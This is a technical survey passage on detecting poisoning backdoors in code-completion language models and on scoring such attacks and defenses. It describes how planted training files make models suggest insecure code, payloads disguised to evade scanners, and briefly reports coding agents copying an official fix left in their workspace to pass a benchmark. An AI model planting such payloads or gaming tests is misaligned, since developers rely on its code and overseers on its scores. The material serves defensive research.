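Neural Cleanse examines every possible target label in turn, which takes little compute when the labels are ten digits. For the face recognition model with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class on average, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

The vocabularies of code models are much larger. Schuster and colleagues used one of 47,000 tokens for Pythia. With a round 50,000, checking each single token at the face model's speed would take about eight and a half days, which a large company could afford. But the payload is usually a call or an argument that takes several tokens. For a payload of 15 tokens, the number of possible targets is

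50,000¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

At 14.6 seconds each, the search would take about 10⁶⁴ years.

The problem is somewhat easier than this number makes it look, because nearly all of those sequences are nonsense and a defender could search only for calls known to be insecure. BAIT and CodeScan, two scanners described later, avoid enumerating sequences by working from text that the model generates.

Even if the list of targets were shorter, each target could be written in many ways. A programmer can name the key `key`, `k` or `secret`, put an argument on a new line, or store a setting in a variable first. If a line contains three names and each could plausibly be any of a thousand words, there are a billion ways to write it. All of these versions have the same flaw, and the model's probability is spread across them. A model could therefore suggest the flaw most of the time without giving any one version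 an unusually high probability, and a test that compares exact sequences would find no outlier.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes a method called STS that avoids the loop over classes. It searches for a change that makes the model's predictions for all images similar, whichever class they end up in. This solves the problem of excessive computation, but the method still relies on the assumption that no small change has that effect on a clean model, which is false for a language model.

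### Code models have forced outputs without any poison

If `import numpy as` is added to the end of almost any Python file, a clean code model will suggest `np`. Schuster and colleagues mention this example because the model is almost 100% confident. By the definition that Neural Cleanse and STS use, these three words are a small trigger that sends every input to the same output, even though nobody planted them. Code has so many such idioms that a search for short triggers would find them for a great many tokens in a clean model, and a planted trigger would not stand out among them.

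STRIP has the same difficulty. Gao and colleagues suggest adapting it to text by replacing random words and checking whether the prediction stays the same. A clean code model would complete `import numpy as` the same way however much of the file above it the defender scrambled, so STRIP would flag ordinary Python.

It could also miss the real attack. When the trigger is a coding situation, such as choosing an AES mode, the prompt contains no foreign phrase that can stay fixed while the rest changes. Replacing the words that make up the situation removes the trigger for the payload. If those words stay, a clean model will also give a steady answer, because programmers have strong habits.

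For one real project tested by Schuster and colleagues, the clean GPT-2 gave CBC a probability of 91.7% and ECB 3.8%, with the rest spread over a few other options. The entropy of that prediction is a little over half a bit. They also tried a version of their model-poisoning attack that mixed secure examples with the insecure ones to hold the model's confidence in the payload at around 50%. If the other half went to CBC, the entropy would be one bit. STRIP treats low entropy as the warning sign, so it would rate the poisoned prediction as safer than the clean one.

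Gao and colleagues knew that STRIP had a related weakness on images. They planted a trigger that worked only on certain kinds of picture, such as animals and cars but not ships, and concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has examples of the poison. They considered this a special case outside their threat model, but in attacks on code completion, triggers normally work only in the right context.

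### What if one token is the label?

The strongest objection to this argument is that the defender doesn't need to treat the whole completion as the output, because many payloads depend on a single token. The defender could treat `ECB` as a class, collect every position in the training data where `ECB` comes next, and look for a separate group among them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 50,000 classes, which is a lot but not impossible to check.

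This is a reasonable idea for the ECB payload, and it restores the grouping by class, but not the disagreement between input and label. A class of images labeled 7 contains real 7s and disguised 3s, while the class `ECB` contains insecure lines from honest programmers and insecure lines from an attacker. Schuster's team planted its lines in real files, so the two groups may hardly differ.

The poison may not be a minority in this class either. Schuster and colleagues report that only 2% of the repositories in their training corpus, about 56 of 2,800, contained code that selects an AES mode, and most of those presumably didn't choose ECB. The attacker added 800 files that did. Activation clustering treats the smaller cluster as the poison, so even if it separated the two groups perfectly, the defender would probably remove the clean files and keep the poisoned ones.

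Other payloads have no decisive token. In `verify=False`, the last token is `False`, one of the most common words in Python, so nearly all the examples in that class would have nothing to do with certificates. TrojanPuzzle is even harder for this defense to catch because its poison files leave out the word `render`. A defender who collected every position where `render` comes next would not find the planted calls there.

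A defender who already suspects `ECB` can simply search the training files for it, and the label-based method adds little to that.

Grouping by token also matters for the mathematics of spectral signatures. Tran, Li and Mądry prove that their method can separate the poison if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. When 5% of a class is poison, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. Without classes, the defender has to run the method on the whole dataset, where the poisoned share is much smaller. In the main experiment by Aghakhani's team it was 0.2%, which raises the required distance to about 55σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method could work at smaller distances. Still, the guarantee gets weaker just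 where an attacker on code would operate, and a collection of all kinds of Python varies far more than a collection of 7s.

### Trials on GPT-2 and Pythia

Schuster and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on their own attacks. They assumed that both methods need some known poison, so they gave the defender files from the attacker's own set, a large advantage that no real defender would have. This was close to the most favorable test of the one-token idea, since the methods only had to separate inputs with a known payload from inputs without it.

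The table gives the recall (the share of poisoned inputs the method flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flagged).

| Model, payload and attack | Clustering: recall | Clustering: false positives | Spectral: recall | Spectral: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, untargeted | 86.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, untargeted | 75.0% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 48.8% |
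| GPT-2, ECB, targeted | 92.3% | 41.2% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3, targeted | 73.0% | 42.9% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| Pythia, ECB, untargeted | 100.0% | 87.5% | 39.0% | 54.8% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, untargeted | 100.0% | 33.6% | 98.0% | 20.5% |
| Pythia, ECB, targeted | 100.0% | 54.9% | 42.3% | 50.1% |
| Pythia, SSLv3, targeted | 99.7% | 44.5% | 100.0% | 17.8% |

Some of the high recall figures come with high false positive rates. Suppose a defender has 100,000 harmless files and 800 poisoned ones, and the rates for GPT-2 with the untargeted ECB attack hold. Clustering would remove 688 poisoned files and 81,000 harmless ones. The defender would lose most of the training data, while the share of poisoned files would fall only from 0.8% to about 0.6%, with 112 of them left.

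Spectral signatures did worse. In six of the eight rows, the method flagged harmless inputs more often than poisoned ones, so removing inputs at random would have worked better. These include all four rows for GPT-2, the newer of the two designs.

The exception is SSLv3 on Pythia, where spectral signatures found nearly all the poison but also flagged about a fifth of the harmless inputs. Data poisoning also had its clearest success on Pythia with this payload, so the model may have learned something distinctive enough to detect. The failures with ECB on Pythia are less informative, because data poisoning had barely changed the model's suggestions. Even with the best result in the table, a developer would discard 17.8% of the clean data, which is a lot to lose when there may be no poison at all.

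Fine-pruning, which repairs a model instead of finding the poison, did better in the same paper but reduced the models' accuracy.

### A newer test on models that write code from descriptions

GPT-2 is an old model, and a method that failed on it might work on a model with better internal representations. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested both methods on three later models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, which write Python code from English descriptions. It used the attack from *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues, 2023), which poisoned about 3% of a training set. The attack adds no trigger and keeps the description, but replaces the secure code with an insecure version that does the same job. The insecure code still fits the description, so once again no label is wrong.

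Improta used a training set of 1,200 examples and raised the poisoned share from 0% to 20% in steps of 60 examples. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that are truly poisoned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. Spectral signatures scored at most 0.34, on CodeT5+ with 20% poison, and activation clustering scored at most 0.40, on AST-T5 with the same share. Clustering was also inconsistent on clean data, where one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples for CodeT5+ and another flagged only 1%. Static analysis did better than either method.

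Spectral signatures did somewhat better on CodeT5+ than the F1 score suggests. At 20% poison, the method had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.25, flagging about 120 examples, of which about 60 were poisoned. Recall was low partly because the method flagged so few examples that it could have found at most half of the 240 poisoned ones. The precision was two and a half times what random selection would give. At 5% poison, precision was 0.14, which is also better than chance, but means that 86% of the flagged examples were harmless. These results suggest that CodeT5+'s representations contained some signal of the poisoning. CodeBERT's representations contained almost none, and only 3% of the examples flagged at 20% poison were poisoned.

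The test has some clear limits. CodeT5+ and AST-T5 had 220 and 226 million parameters, and 1,200 short examples are a tiny dataset. The paper reports how closely the models' code matched the reference answers but not how often the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code. If the attack hardly changed a model, there would have been little for these methods to find. The 20% rate favors the defender, however, since an attacker would rarely control so much of the data. I would not take the exact scores as a guide to current code models, but they give no reason to expect a label-based method to work on one. <br>

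### Looking for odd files instead

Schuster and colleagues also considered ways to detect the poison without looking inside the model, such as searching for unusually large repositories. The attack's 800 files contain about 180,000 lines, and only 1.5% of repositories have more or bigger files. But repositories of more than 180,000 lines supplied about 42% of the code in the training corpus, so a developer can't simply drop them. An attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

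For the targeted attack, the team used MOSS, a tool that measures how similar two programs are, to compare the target's files with the attacker's poison files. It matched 42 lines on average, and 46 when they compared the target's files with random files from the training corpus. The poison files contained text copied from the target, but too little to make the whole file look similar.

A company could use a more precise search against a targeted attack, looking in the training data for outside files that contain its own copyright line or the names of its in-house modules. Schuster and colleagues expect this to be effective because the identifying text is often unique to the target. The search protects only those who look for their own identifying text, and only if they or the model's developer can search the training data. It does not protect against an untargeted attack.

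### Where label-based methods still work

These methods remain useful for models that classify code. A defect detector, for example, labels each function vulnerable or safe. An attacker could add an odd but harmless line to some vulnerable functions in its training data, mislabel them as safe, and later use the same line to get vulnerable code past the detector. The planted functions would all be in the "safe" class, where defenders can look for them with spectral signatures or activation clustering.

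Researchers are still improving the methods for such models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it tested on code models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Its detector and the one in *SCRUB-FL* (2026) both calculate scores separately for each label, so these newer versions still need data that is divided into classes.

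Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to a detector with only two classes. With two pattern sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so both have an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. The index can never reach 2, however small the planted trigger is. A defender would have to compare the sizes with those from a clean model instead.

Defenses that search for a target label can still help protect a coding assistant if a classifier helps filter its training data or check its suggestions, because an attacker could poison that classifier too. For the code model itself, the defender needs a method that can assess what code does. For example, the method has to detect that two differently written lines both turn off certificate checks, and determine whether that is dangerous in the particular program.

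## Deciding whether a completion is vulnerable

To score an attack or a defense, evaluators must first decide which completions are vulnerable. The measured vulnerability rate for the same code can vary by tens of percentage points depending on the method.

### Five ways to judge a completion

A method can go wrong by accepting vulnerable code or by rejecting safe code.

| Method | Vulnerable code it accepts | Safe code it rejects | Cost |
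|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the payload's text | The same flaw written differently, and every other flaw | Harmless uses of the same call | Almost nothing |
| Static analysis | Flaws that no rule covers | Code that fits a rule but is harmless in context | Little per file, though some tools charge a fee and each supports only certain languages |
| Language model as judge | Some disguised flaws | Often, code with no flaw at all | One or more model calls per completion |
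| Exploit tests | Flaws for which nobody wrote an exploit | Secure code that behaves differently from what the test expects | Expert time for each task, and code that can run |
| Expert reading | Flaws the reader overlooks | Code whose safety depends on context the reader can't see | A minute or more per completion |

Text matching suits poisoning experiments because the researchers know the payload. Aghakhani and colleagues counted a completion only if it contained the exact flaw they had planted. In their SQL injection experiment, they counted queries with quotation marks around the placeholders but not queries built by pasting the visitor's input into a string, which are also open to injection. Their count therefore shows whether the poison worked, but it is a poor measure of whether the model writes safe code.

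Static analysis covers more flaws, but the tools disagree. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, ran three analyzers on the same code from one model. CodeQL rated 98.8% of it secure, Bandit 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. They then checked a random sample of another model's code by hand and found 21 vulnerable pieces. The paper's counts for that sample add up to 42, although it gives the sample size as 44.

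| Analyzer | Vulnerable completions missed | Safe completions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 19 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Bandit | 18 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Bearer | 12 of 21 | 6 of 21 |

Given its error rates, Bearer would flag 29% of completions from a model that never wrote vulnerable code, and only 43% from a model that always did. A successful attack could therefore look like a small change in the share of flagged completions. But these error rates come from a small sample with many kinds of flaw. A rule written for one known payload can do much better, as the Semgrep rule for the direct Jinja2 call did on the SIMPLE poison files.

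Language models made the opposite mistake in the same test. They missed at most one vulnerable completion but flagged nearly all the safe ones. One model flagged a program for leaking sensitive data through its logs, though the program didn't write any logs.

Exploit tests run the code and check what it does, so the way the code is written doesn't matter. A test for the ECB payload can encrypt two identical blocks and check whether the ciphertexts match. A test for `verify=False` can direct the program to a server with an invalid certificate and see whether it connects. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *BaxBench*, point out that a successful exploit proves the code is insecure, but code can still be vulnerable when every exploit fails. The share of programs that pass the tests is therefore an upper bound on the share that are secure.

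Exploit tests can also reject safe code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used security tests from real projects in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability. Such tests may check for details of the original fix and fail a different solution that is just as secure, so the researchers reviewed every security test by hand and rewrote the ones that did this.

The bigger obstacle for a defender is that the code has to run. Poisoning experiments often use prompts cut from the middle of real files, and many of these won't run without the rest of their project, a database, or a web server. A defender can instead write small, complete programs around the security-sensitive step, but these look less like the files in which developers will use the model.

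Experts can judge code that doesn't run, and they find much that static analysis misses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of GitHub Copilot's code in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 73.84%. But reading is slow. Researchers checked 10,800 completions by hand for *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, which introduced CodeBreaker. At one minute each, that would take 180 hours.

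Experts can also disagree about whether code is vulnerable. Dai and colleagues illustrate CodeQL's misses with a function that runs a backup script chosen by the caller. They classify it as command injection (CWE-78) because it doesn't check the script for malicious commands. But the task was to run the script provided, and another expert could reasonably call the code safe if only an administrator can choose the script.

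### Counting prompts and counting completions

Once each completion has a verdict, there are two common ways to turn the verdicts into a rate. Suppose a tester gives the model m prompts and generates n completions for each, and cᵢ of the completions for prompt i contain the payload. The share of completions with the payload is

(Σ cᵢ) / (m × n).

The other rate is attack@k, the share of prompts with the payload in at least one of k completions. Aghakhani and colleagues looked only at the first k of the n completions, so their result depends on the order in which the completions happened to appear. Averaging over every possible choice of k completions removes this dependence:

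attack@k = (1/m) Σ [1 − C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Tests of working code use the same formula, under the name pass@k. For k = 1 it gives the share of completions.

The CodeBreaker experiments show how much the two rates can differ. This table gives the results for two older attacks after one epoch, with a comment as the trigger and ten completions per prompt.

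| Attack | Prompts with at least one insecure completion | Insecure completions |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 22 of 40 (55%) | 154 of 400 (38.5%) |
| COVERT | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 25 of 400 (6.25%) |

SIMPLE looks about two and a half times as successful as COVERT when success is counted by prompt, and six times as successful when it is counted by completion. On the prompts where each attack worked at least once, SIMPLE produced the payload in about seven of ten completions and COVERT in about three.

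The two rates can move in opposite directions. Between the second and third epochs, COVERT's prompt count fell from 11 to 7, while its count of insecure completions rose from 29 to 32. Someone who looked only at prompts would conclude that longer training had weakened the attack.

The share of completions that are insecure is the better estimate of the risk to a developer who accepts the first suggestion. Attack@k is more relevant when an assistant displays several suggestions or the developer keeps asking for new ones, but it becomes less informative as k grows. If half of all completions are insecure on every prompt, attack@10 is 99.9%, and a defense that reduces the share to 25% lowers attack@10 only to 94%.

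### Choices that move the score

**Sampling temperature.** The temperature T controls how randomly the software chooses each token. The software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the insecure option has a probability of 10% at temperature 1 and the secure option has 90%, the insecure option drops to 0.002% at temperature 0.2. The chance of at least one insecure suggestion in ten completions is then 65% at temperature 1 and 0.02% at temperature 0.2. If the insecure option is the more probable one, lowering the temperature makes it more likely, so a probability of 60% at temperature 1 becomes 88% at 0.2.

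Aghakhani and colleagues tested three levels of randomness, temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and kept the highest rate. The CodeBreaker paper also reports the highest of three. This is standard practice for measuring what a code model can do, but a coding assistant's temperature is set before the results are known. Keeping the highest rate also tends to inflate it by chance. If the true rate were 40% at all three temperatures, the highest of three independent runs with 40 prompts each would average nearly 47%. The real runs shared their prompts, so the inflation was probably smaller.

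A defender needs to know both how often completions contain the attacker's exact flaw and how often they contain any flaw. Counting only the exact flaw lowers the attack rate and can make a defense look better than it is. In the SQL experiment, for example, a defense might stop the model from putting quotation marks around placeholders, but the model might then start pasting input into the query. The attack rate would fall to zero, even though the code would be no safer. Counting every flaw, however, includes mistakes the model would have made without the attack.

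In the path traversal experiment, the model produced the flaw for 5 of 40 prompts (12.5%) before fine-tuning. After ten epochs of fine-tuning with TrojanPuzzle, it did so for 7 of 40, an attack@10 of 17.5%. Most of that 17.5% may therefore not be due to the attack.

The clean rate also depends on k, the number of completions. For path traversal it was 2.5% at k = 1 and 12.5% at both k = 10 and k = 50. For SQL injection it stayed at 2.5% up to k = 10 and reached 10% at k = 50. A fair comparison should therefore use the same k for both models. The best control is a copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way without the poison. It is better than the untuned model because fine-tuning on ordinary Python can itself make a flaw more or less common.

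Prompts without the trigger provide another control. In one CodeBreaker experiment, the trigger was an unrelated import line. After one epoch, the model poisoned with COVERT produced insecure code for 10 of 40 prompts with the trigger and 11 of 40 without it. Counted by completion, 72 of 400 were insecure with the trigger and 41 of 400 without it. The poison had made the model less safe in general, so the results with the trigger alone would overstate the trigger's effect.

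The same paper also lists SIMPLE's 154 insecure completions as zero, on the grounds that static analysis or GPT-4 would have caught them. Zero is a fair count for a company that scans every suggestion and acts on the warnings, but the count is still 154 for anyone who doesn't.

### Why the code also has to work

An empty completion has no vulnerabilities, and neither does a function that returns nothing or a page of nonsense. If a tester measures only security, a broken model can get a perfect score, and a defense that damages the model can look like a success.

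Dai and colleagues found this problem in four published methods for making models write more secure code. In one of their examples, the original program created files in a way that allowed path traversal, and the "secure" version contained only the import lines and the first line of the function. Across a larger set of tasks, a method called PromSec turned 63 of DeepSeek-Coder's working but vulnerable programs into programs that passed the scanners but no longer worked. Another method, SVEN, did the same to 69 programs. In 92% of PromSec's cases, it had removed the code with the flaw. Some of SVEN's output was just the word "task" repeated.

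Scoring security and functionality separately would have hidden the damage PromSec did. With PromSec, the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs that Bandit passed as secure rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, but the share that passed all the functional tests on the same tasks fell from 50.8% to 31.7%. The share that passed the functional tests and had no warning from any of the three analyzers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%, so PromSec made the model less useful overall.

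That combined measure is called Secure-Pass@1. It gives no credit to a program that fails one test out of ten, although a developer might fix it in a minute. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a softer version:

SAFE@k = (1/k) Σ secureᵢ × (e^(passᵢ) − 1) / (e − 1),

where secureᵢ is 1 if the scanners find nothing in completion i and 0 otherwise, and passᵢ is the share of functional tests it passes. A secure program that passes half its tests earns 0.38 instead of zero. This helps when comparing weak models that rarely solve a whole task. It gives every vulnerable program zero, however, so it can't distinguish a working program with a planted flaw from useless code with a flaw.

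To measure an attack, a tester needs to count the completions that both work and contain the payload. CodeBreaker excludes non-working completions from its counts. In its Jinja2 experiment, 97.2% of the completions related to the payload worked when attackers had rewritten the payload to evade static analysis. The figure was 84.6% for the most heavily disguised payload, partly because a 128-token limit cut off some longer completions. Testers therefore also need to report the maximum completion length.

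The rate of vulnerable code also depends on whether a tester divides by all tasks or only by the tasks a model solved. Zhao and colleagues gave programming tasks to coding agents, which edit a project and run code on their own. Using the SWE-agent framework, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 18.3% and 6.5%. Claude therefore produced working but vulnerable code for 45.2% of all tasks, nearly four times Gemini's 11.8%. But as a share of the tasks each model solved, the rates were 79% for Claude and 64% for Gemini. Most of the apparent difference in safety came from Gemini solving fewer tasks.

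### Benchmarks that run both kinds of test

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests each program for both function and security, and concludes that earlier evaluations were seriously inaccurate. Its benchmark closely resembles code completion because the model receives the import lines, a function's first line and a comment describing the job without mentioning security, and must write the rest. The benchmark has 119 tasks in five languages and covers 31 types of weakness.

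Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models and generated 100 programs per task. Among the newest flagship models from seven families, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest.

These averages hide large differences between flaws. Log injection (CWE-117) lets an attacker forge log entries. In every family, nearly all the working programs for tasks that could lead to this flaw were vulnerable to it. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakness types the team examined most closely. For a defender worried about one payload, the result for that weakness is more useful than the overall score.

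CWEval also reports func-sec@k, the chance that at least one of k programs both works and is secure. A larger k makes a model look better on this measure and worse on attack@k. If half of a model's programs work and are secure and the other half contain the payload, func-sec@10 and attack@10 are both 99.9%, so the single-attempt score is easier to interpret.

BaxBench tests models on the larger task of writing a complete web backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, and experts wrote the exploits. In early 2025, the best of 11 models, all now dated, produced a working backend that withstood the exploits in 35% of tasks, and about half of the working backends were exploitable.

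SusVibes, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task involves a feature that a human programmer had once implemented with a vulnerability. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* uses SusVibes to rank current coding agents.

| Agent and model | Results from | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
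| Cursor with GPT-5.5 | Endor Labs, April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | Endor Labs, July 2026 | 82.6% | 19.6% |

In July, the highest security score Endor Labs reported was 29%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5. It has since ranked Fable 5.1 first. The scores are much lower than on CWEval, partly because the tasks are harder. The reference solutions average 175 lines in projects of more than 200,000 lines. The researchers also chose tasks on which a programmer had already made a security mistake, so the results don't show how often agents write vulnerable code in everyday work.

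Small differences on this leaderboard mean little. In April, Haynes (2026) reported a security score of 22.9% for Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7, but the June leaderboard lists the same run at 18.4%. GPT-5.4 in Codex rose from 17.3% to 21.8%. Endor Labs has reported that some tests gave unreliable results and that some agents copied the official fix from a file left in the workspace, which could explain such changes. Even without these problems, a score of 24% on about 180 tasks, with one run per task, has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

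None of these benchmarks looks for planted behavior, so a good score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

### A scoring procedure

A defender who wants to measure an attack or test a defense can proceed as follows.

1. Decide in advance what counts as the flaw. Use the temperature, maximum length and number of suggestions that developers will have in practice.
2. Train a clean control from the same base model, with the same data and settings but without the poison. If that is impossible, use an earlier version or a similar model, and treat any difference with more caution.
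3. Collect prompts from many different projects and make two versions of each, with and without the suspected trigger. If the trigger is a coding situation, use similar situations that should not set it off.
4. Run a functional test on every completion and report how many fail.
5. Have two independent judges look for the attacker's exact flaw and for any other vulnerability. Ask an expert to settle disagreements and to check a random sample of the completions on which the judges agree.
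6. Report the share of prompts and the share of completions for both models and both sets of prompts, with an interval around each rate.

The two judges should be of different kinds, such as an exploit test and a static analyzer. In the hand-checked sample, Bearer missed 12 of 21 vulnerable completions and Bandit missed 18. If their mistakes were independent, about half of the vulnerable completions would be missed by both. The share would be higher if two static analyzers tend to miss the same vulnerabilities, which is likely.

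For the share of prompts, a suitable interval is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2m ± z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m),

where p is the measured rate, m is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. SIMPLE's 22 of 40 prompts gives a range of 40% to 69%. COVERT's 9 of 40 gives 12% to 38%. In the path traversal experiment, the ranges are 9% to 32% for TrojanPuzzle after ten epochs and 5% to 26% for the clean model, so those results can't show that any effect of the poison remained. Because both models receive the same prompts, a tester can get a sharper comparison by counting the prompts on which only one of them wrote the flaw.

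The margin of error for the share of insecure completions needs a different calculation, because completions for the same prompt tend to be similar. Treating SIMPLE's 400 completions as independent gives a margin of about 5 percentage points. But its 154 insecure completions came from 22 prompts, and even if they were spread evenly over those prompts, the margin would be about 11 points. To account for this, a tester can repeatedly draw a random set of prompts with replacement, include all of each prompt's completions, and measure how much the insecure share varies from set to set.

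Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty more than adding completions per prompt. If a model never produces the payload on 40 prompts, the true rate could still be almost 9%. With 300 prompts, that upper limit falls to about 1.3%.

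## Telling planted code from ordinary insecure code

An attacker and an honest programmer can write the same insecure line. A defender who finds one in a training file has to work out whether it is dangerous in that program and whether somebody planted it. The code alone is often not enough to answer either question. The defender then has to rely on base rates, meaning how often such lines appear in public code and in the output of unpoisoned models.

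### The same line in different programs

MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file or a piece of text. Comparing a file's MD5 fingerprint before and after copying is good enough to catch accidental damage. But MD5 is a bad way to store passwords, because it is so fast that someone who steals the fingerprints can try billions of guesses per second. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use these two examples in *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* to argue that matching patterns is not enough to detect misuse of cryptography. The table adds three more lines with the same problem.

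| Line | Harmless case | Dangerous case | Information a scanner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hashlib.md5(data)` | Checking a file for accidental damage | Storing a password | What `data` contains and what the program does with the result |
| `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | A test against a server on the same machine | A production program that sends passwords | Which addresses `url` can hold and whether the code runs outside tests |
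| `app.run(host="0.0.0.0")` | Inside a container with no port open to the internet | On a host that anyone can reach | Which ports are open, what the firewall blocks and whether visitors must log in |
| `send_file(name)` | The programmer wrote the file name into the code | The visitor supplies the file name | Whether any part of `name` comes from a visitor and whether the program checks it first |

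Static analysis can often decide the `send_file` case. A rule that tracks data through the program can detect whether the file name comes from a web request, as long as the scanned code includes every step between the request and the call. It may still fail to recognize a check that the programmer wrote by hand.

The certificate case is harder because many programs read the address from a settings file that is not in the repository. A folder called `tests` is still a good hint.

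A reviewer may not be able to tell from the server's code whether strangers can connect to it. The address `0.0.0.0` makes a server accept connections on all of its machine's network interfaces. Programmers routinely use it inside a container, an isolated environment with its own network, because a server there that listens only on the local address can't receive connections from outside the container. Whether strangers can then connect depends on the command the operator used to start the container and on the firewall.

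Filters for training data usually check less than a whole program. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined functions from the datasets most used to train and test vulnerability detectors. For more than 90% of the functions, they could not decide whether the function was vulnerable without knowing how the rest of the program calls it. One function, for example, divides by a number it receives and crashes if that number is zero, but every caller might rule out zero beforehand. A simple classifier they trained only on word counts also scored about as well as the leading detectors. A good score on these datasets is therefore poor evidence that a detector can tell a dangerous use from a harmless one.

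The MD5 problem also occurs in real programs. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (2022) checked a sample of warnings about `MessageDigest`, the Java interface for MD5 and similar functions, and found that in 22.86% of them the program was not using the function for security. *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild* (2020) reported misuses to the maintainers of open-source projects, and a common complaint was that the MD5 or SHA-1 call had no security purpose. Maintainers have an interest in saying so, but the 2022 sample suggests they are often right.

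### How often the payloads occur without an attacker

Aghakhani and colleagues' payload counts from 18,310 repositories can serve as base rates. After removing duplicates, the team had 614,901 files. The last column of the table is an estimate, scaled up from the part of the collection in which the team counted files with the secure call.

| Payload | Occurrences | Per 100,000 files | Files with the secure call (estimate) |
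|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call to Jinja2 | 7 | 1.1 | 3,600 |
| `yaml.load` with `yaml.Loader` | 87 | 14 | 2,300 |
| `send_file` | 504 | 82 | 230 |

The direct Jinja2 call is so rare that a second one in the same dataset would be worth checking, but `send_file` is about twice as common as its secure alternative. Some of the 504 calls are surely harmless, because a text search matches calls with a fixed file name as well as those with a name that a visitor supplied. The unpoisoned CodeGen model's output is consistent with these counts, since path traversal was the only one of the three flaws that it wrote.

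Broader measurements use general scanners instead of searching for one call. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran 686 Semgrep rules on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of code for training models. The rules flagged 4.98% of the functions. Most warnings concerned issues such as a missing text encoding, and only about a fifth of the flagged functions, or 1% of all functions, had a security problem. Unsafe deserialization was the most common security weakness.

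In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, another public dataset, and it flagged 6,965 of them (6%). Both results depend heavily on the choice of rules. Improta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which PyLint, a tool that also checks style, found problems in 39% to 97% of functions, largely because it flagged indentation and long lines.

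The rate is much higher in security-sensitive code. Yan, Zhang and colleagues scanned 9,403 servers that connect language models to outside tools. Of the 720 that contained cryptographic code, 19.7% misused it. An average over all code is therefore a poor guide to the files a poisoner would imitate, such as those that encrypt data, query databases or send files.

### How often unpoisoned models write vulnerable code

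Models trained on such code reproduce its mistakes. The best-known early measurement is by Pearce and colleagues (2021), who gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks chosen to invite serious weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. It also cites a later study that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. Those models are obsolete, and neither figure is a sensible base rate for a model in use today.

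Newer models do better but still write a lot of vulnerable code. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested four open-weight models on CWEval, and 29.2% of their working programs failed the security test. That share can't be compared directly with the 13% to 28% given earlier for the newest flagship models, because those figures cover all attempts, not just working programs. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that frontier models wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests even when the prompt told them to write secure code.

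According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), the rates are high partly because developers usually don't state their security requirements.

A defender who suspects a particular payload needs to know how often unpoisoned models produce it. Log injection was so common in the CWEval results that an attacker could hardly make it more common, and finding it in a model's output would be very little evidence of poisoning. A model that regularly called Jinja2 directly in Flask programs would be much more suspicious.

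### From base rate to precision

Suppose a defender scans a training set and gets a list of flagged files. Precision, here the share of those files that an attacker planted, depends on the poisoned share of the training set p, the scanner's recall r and its false positive rate f:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p)).

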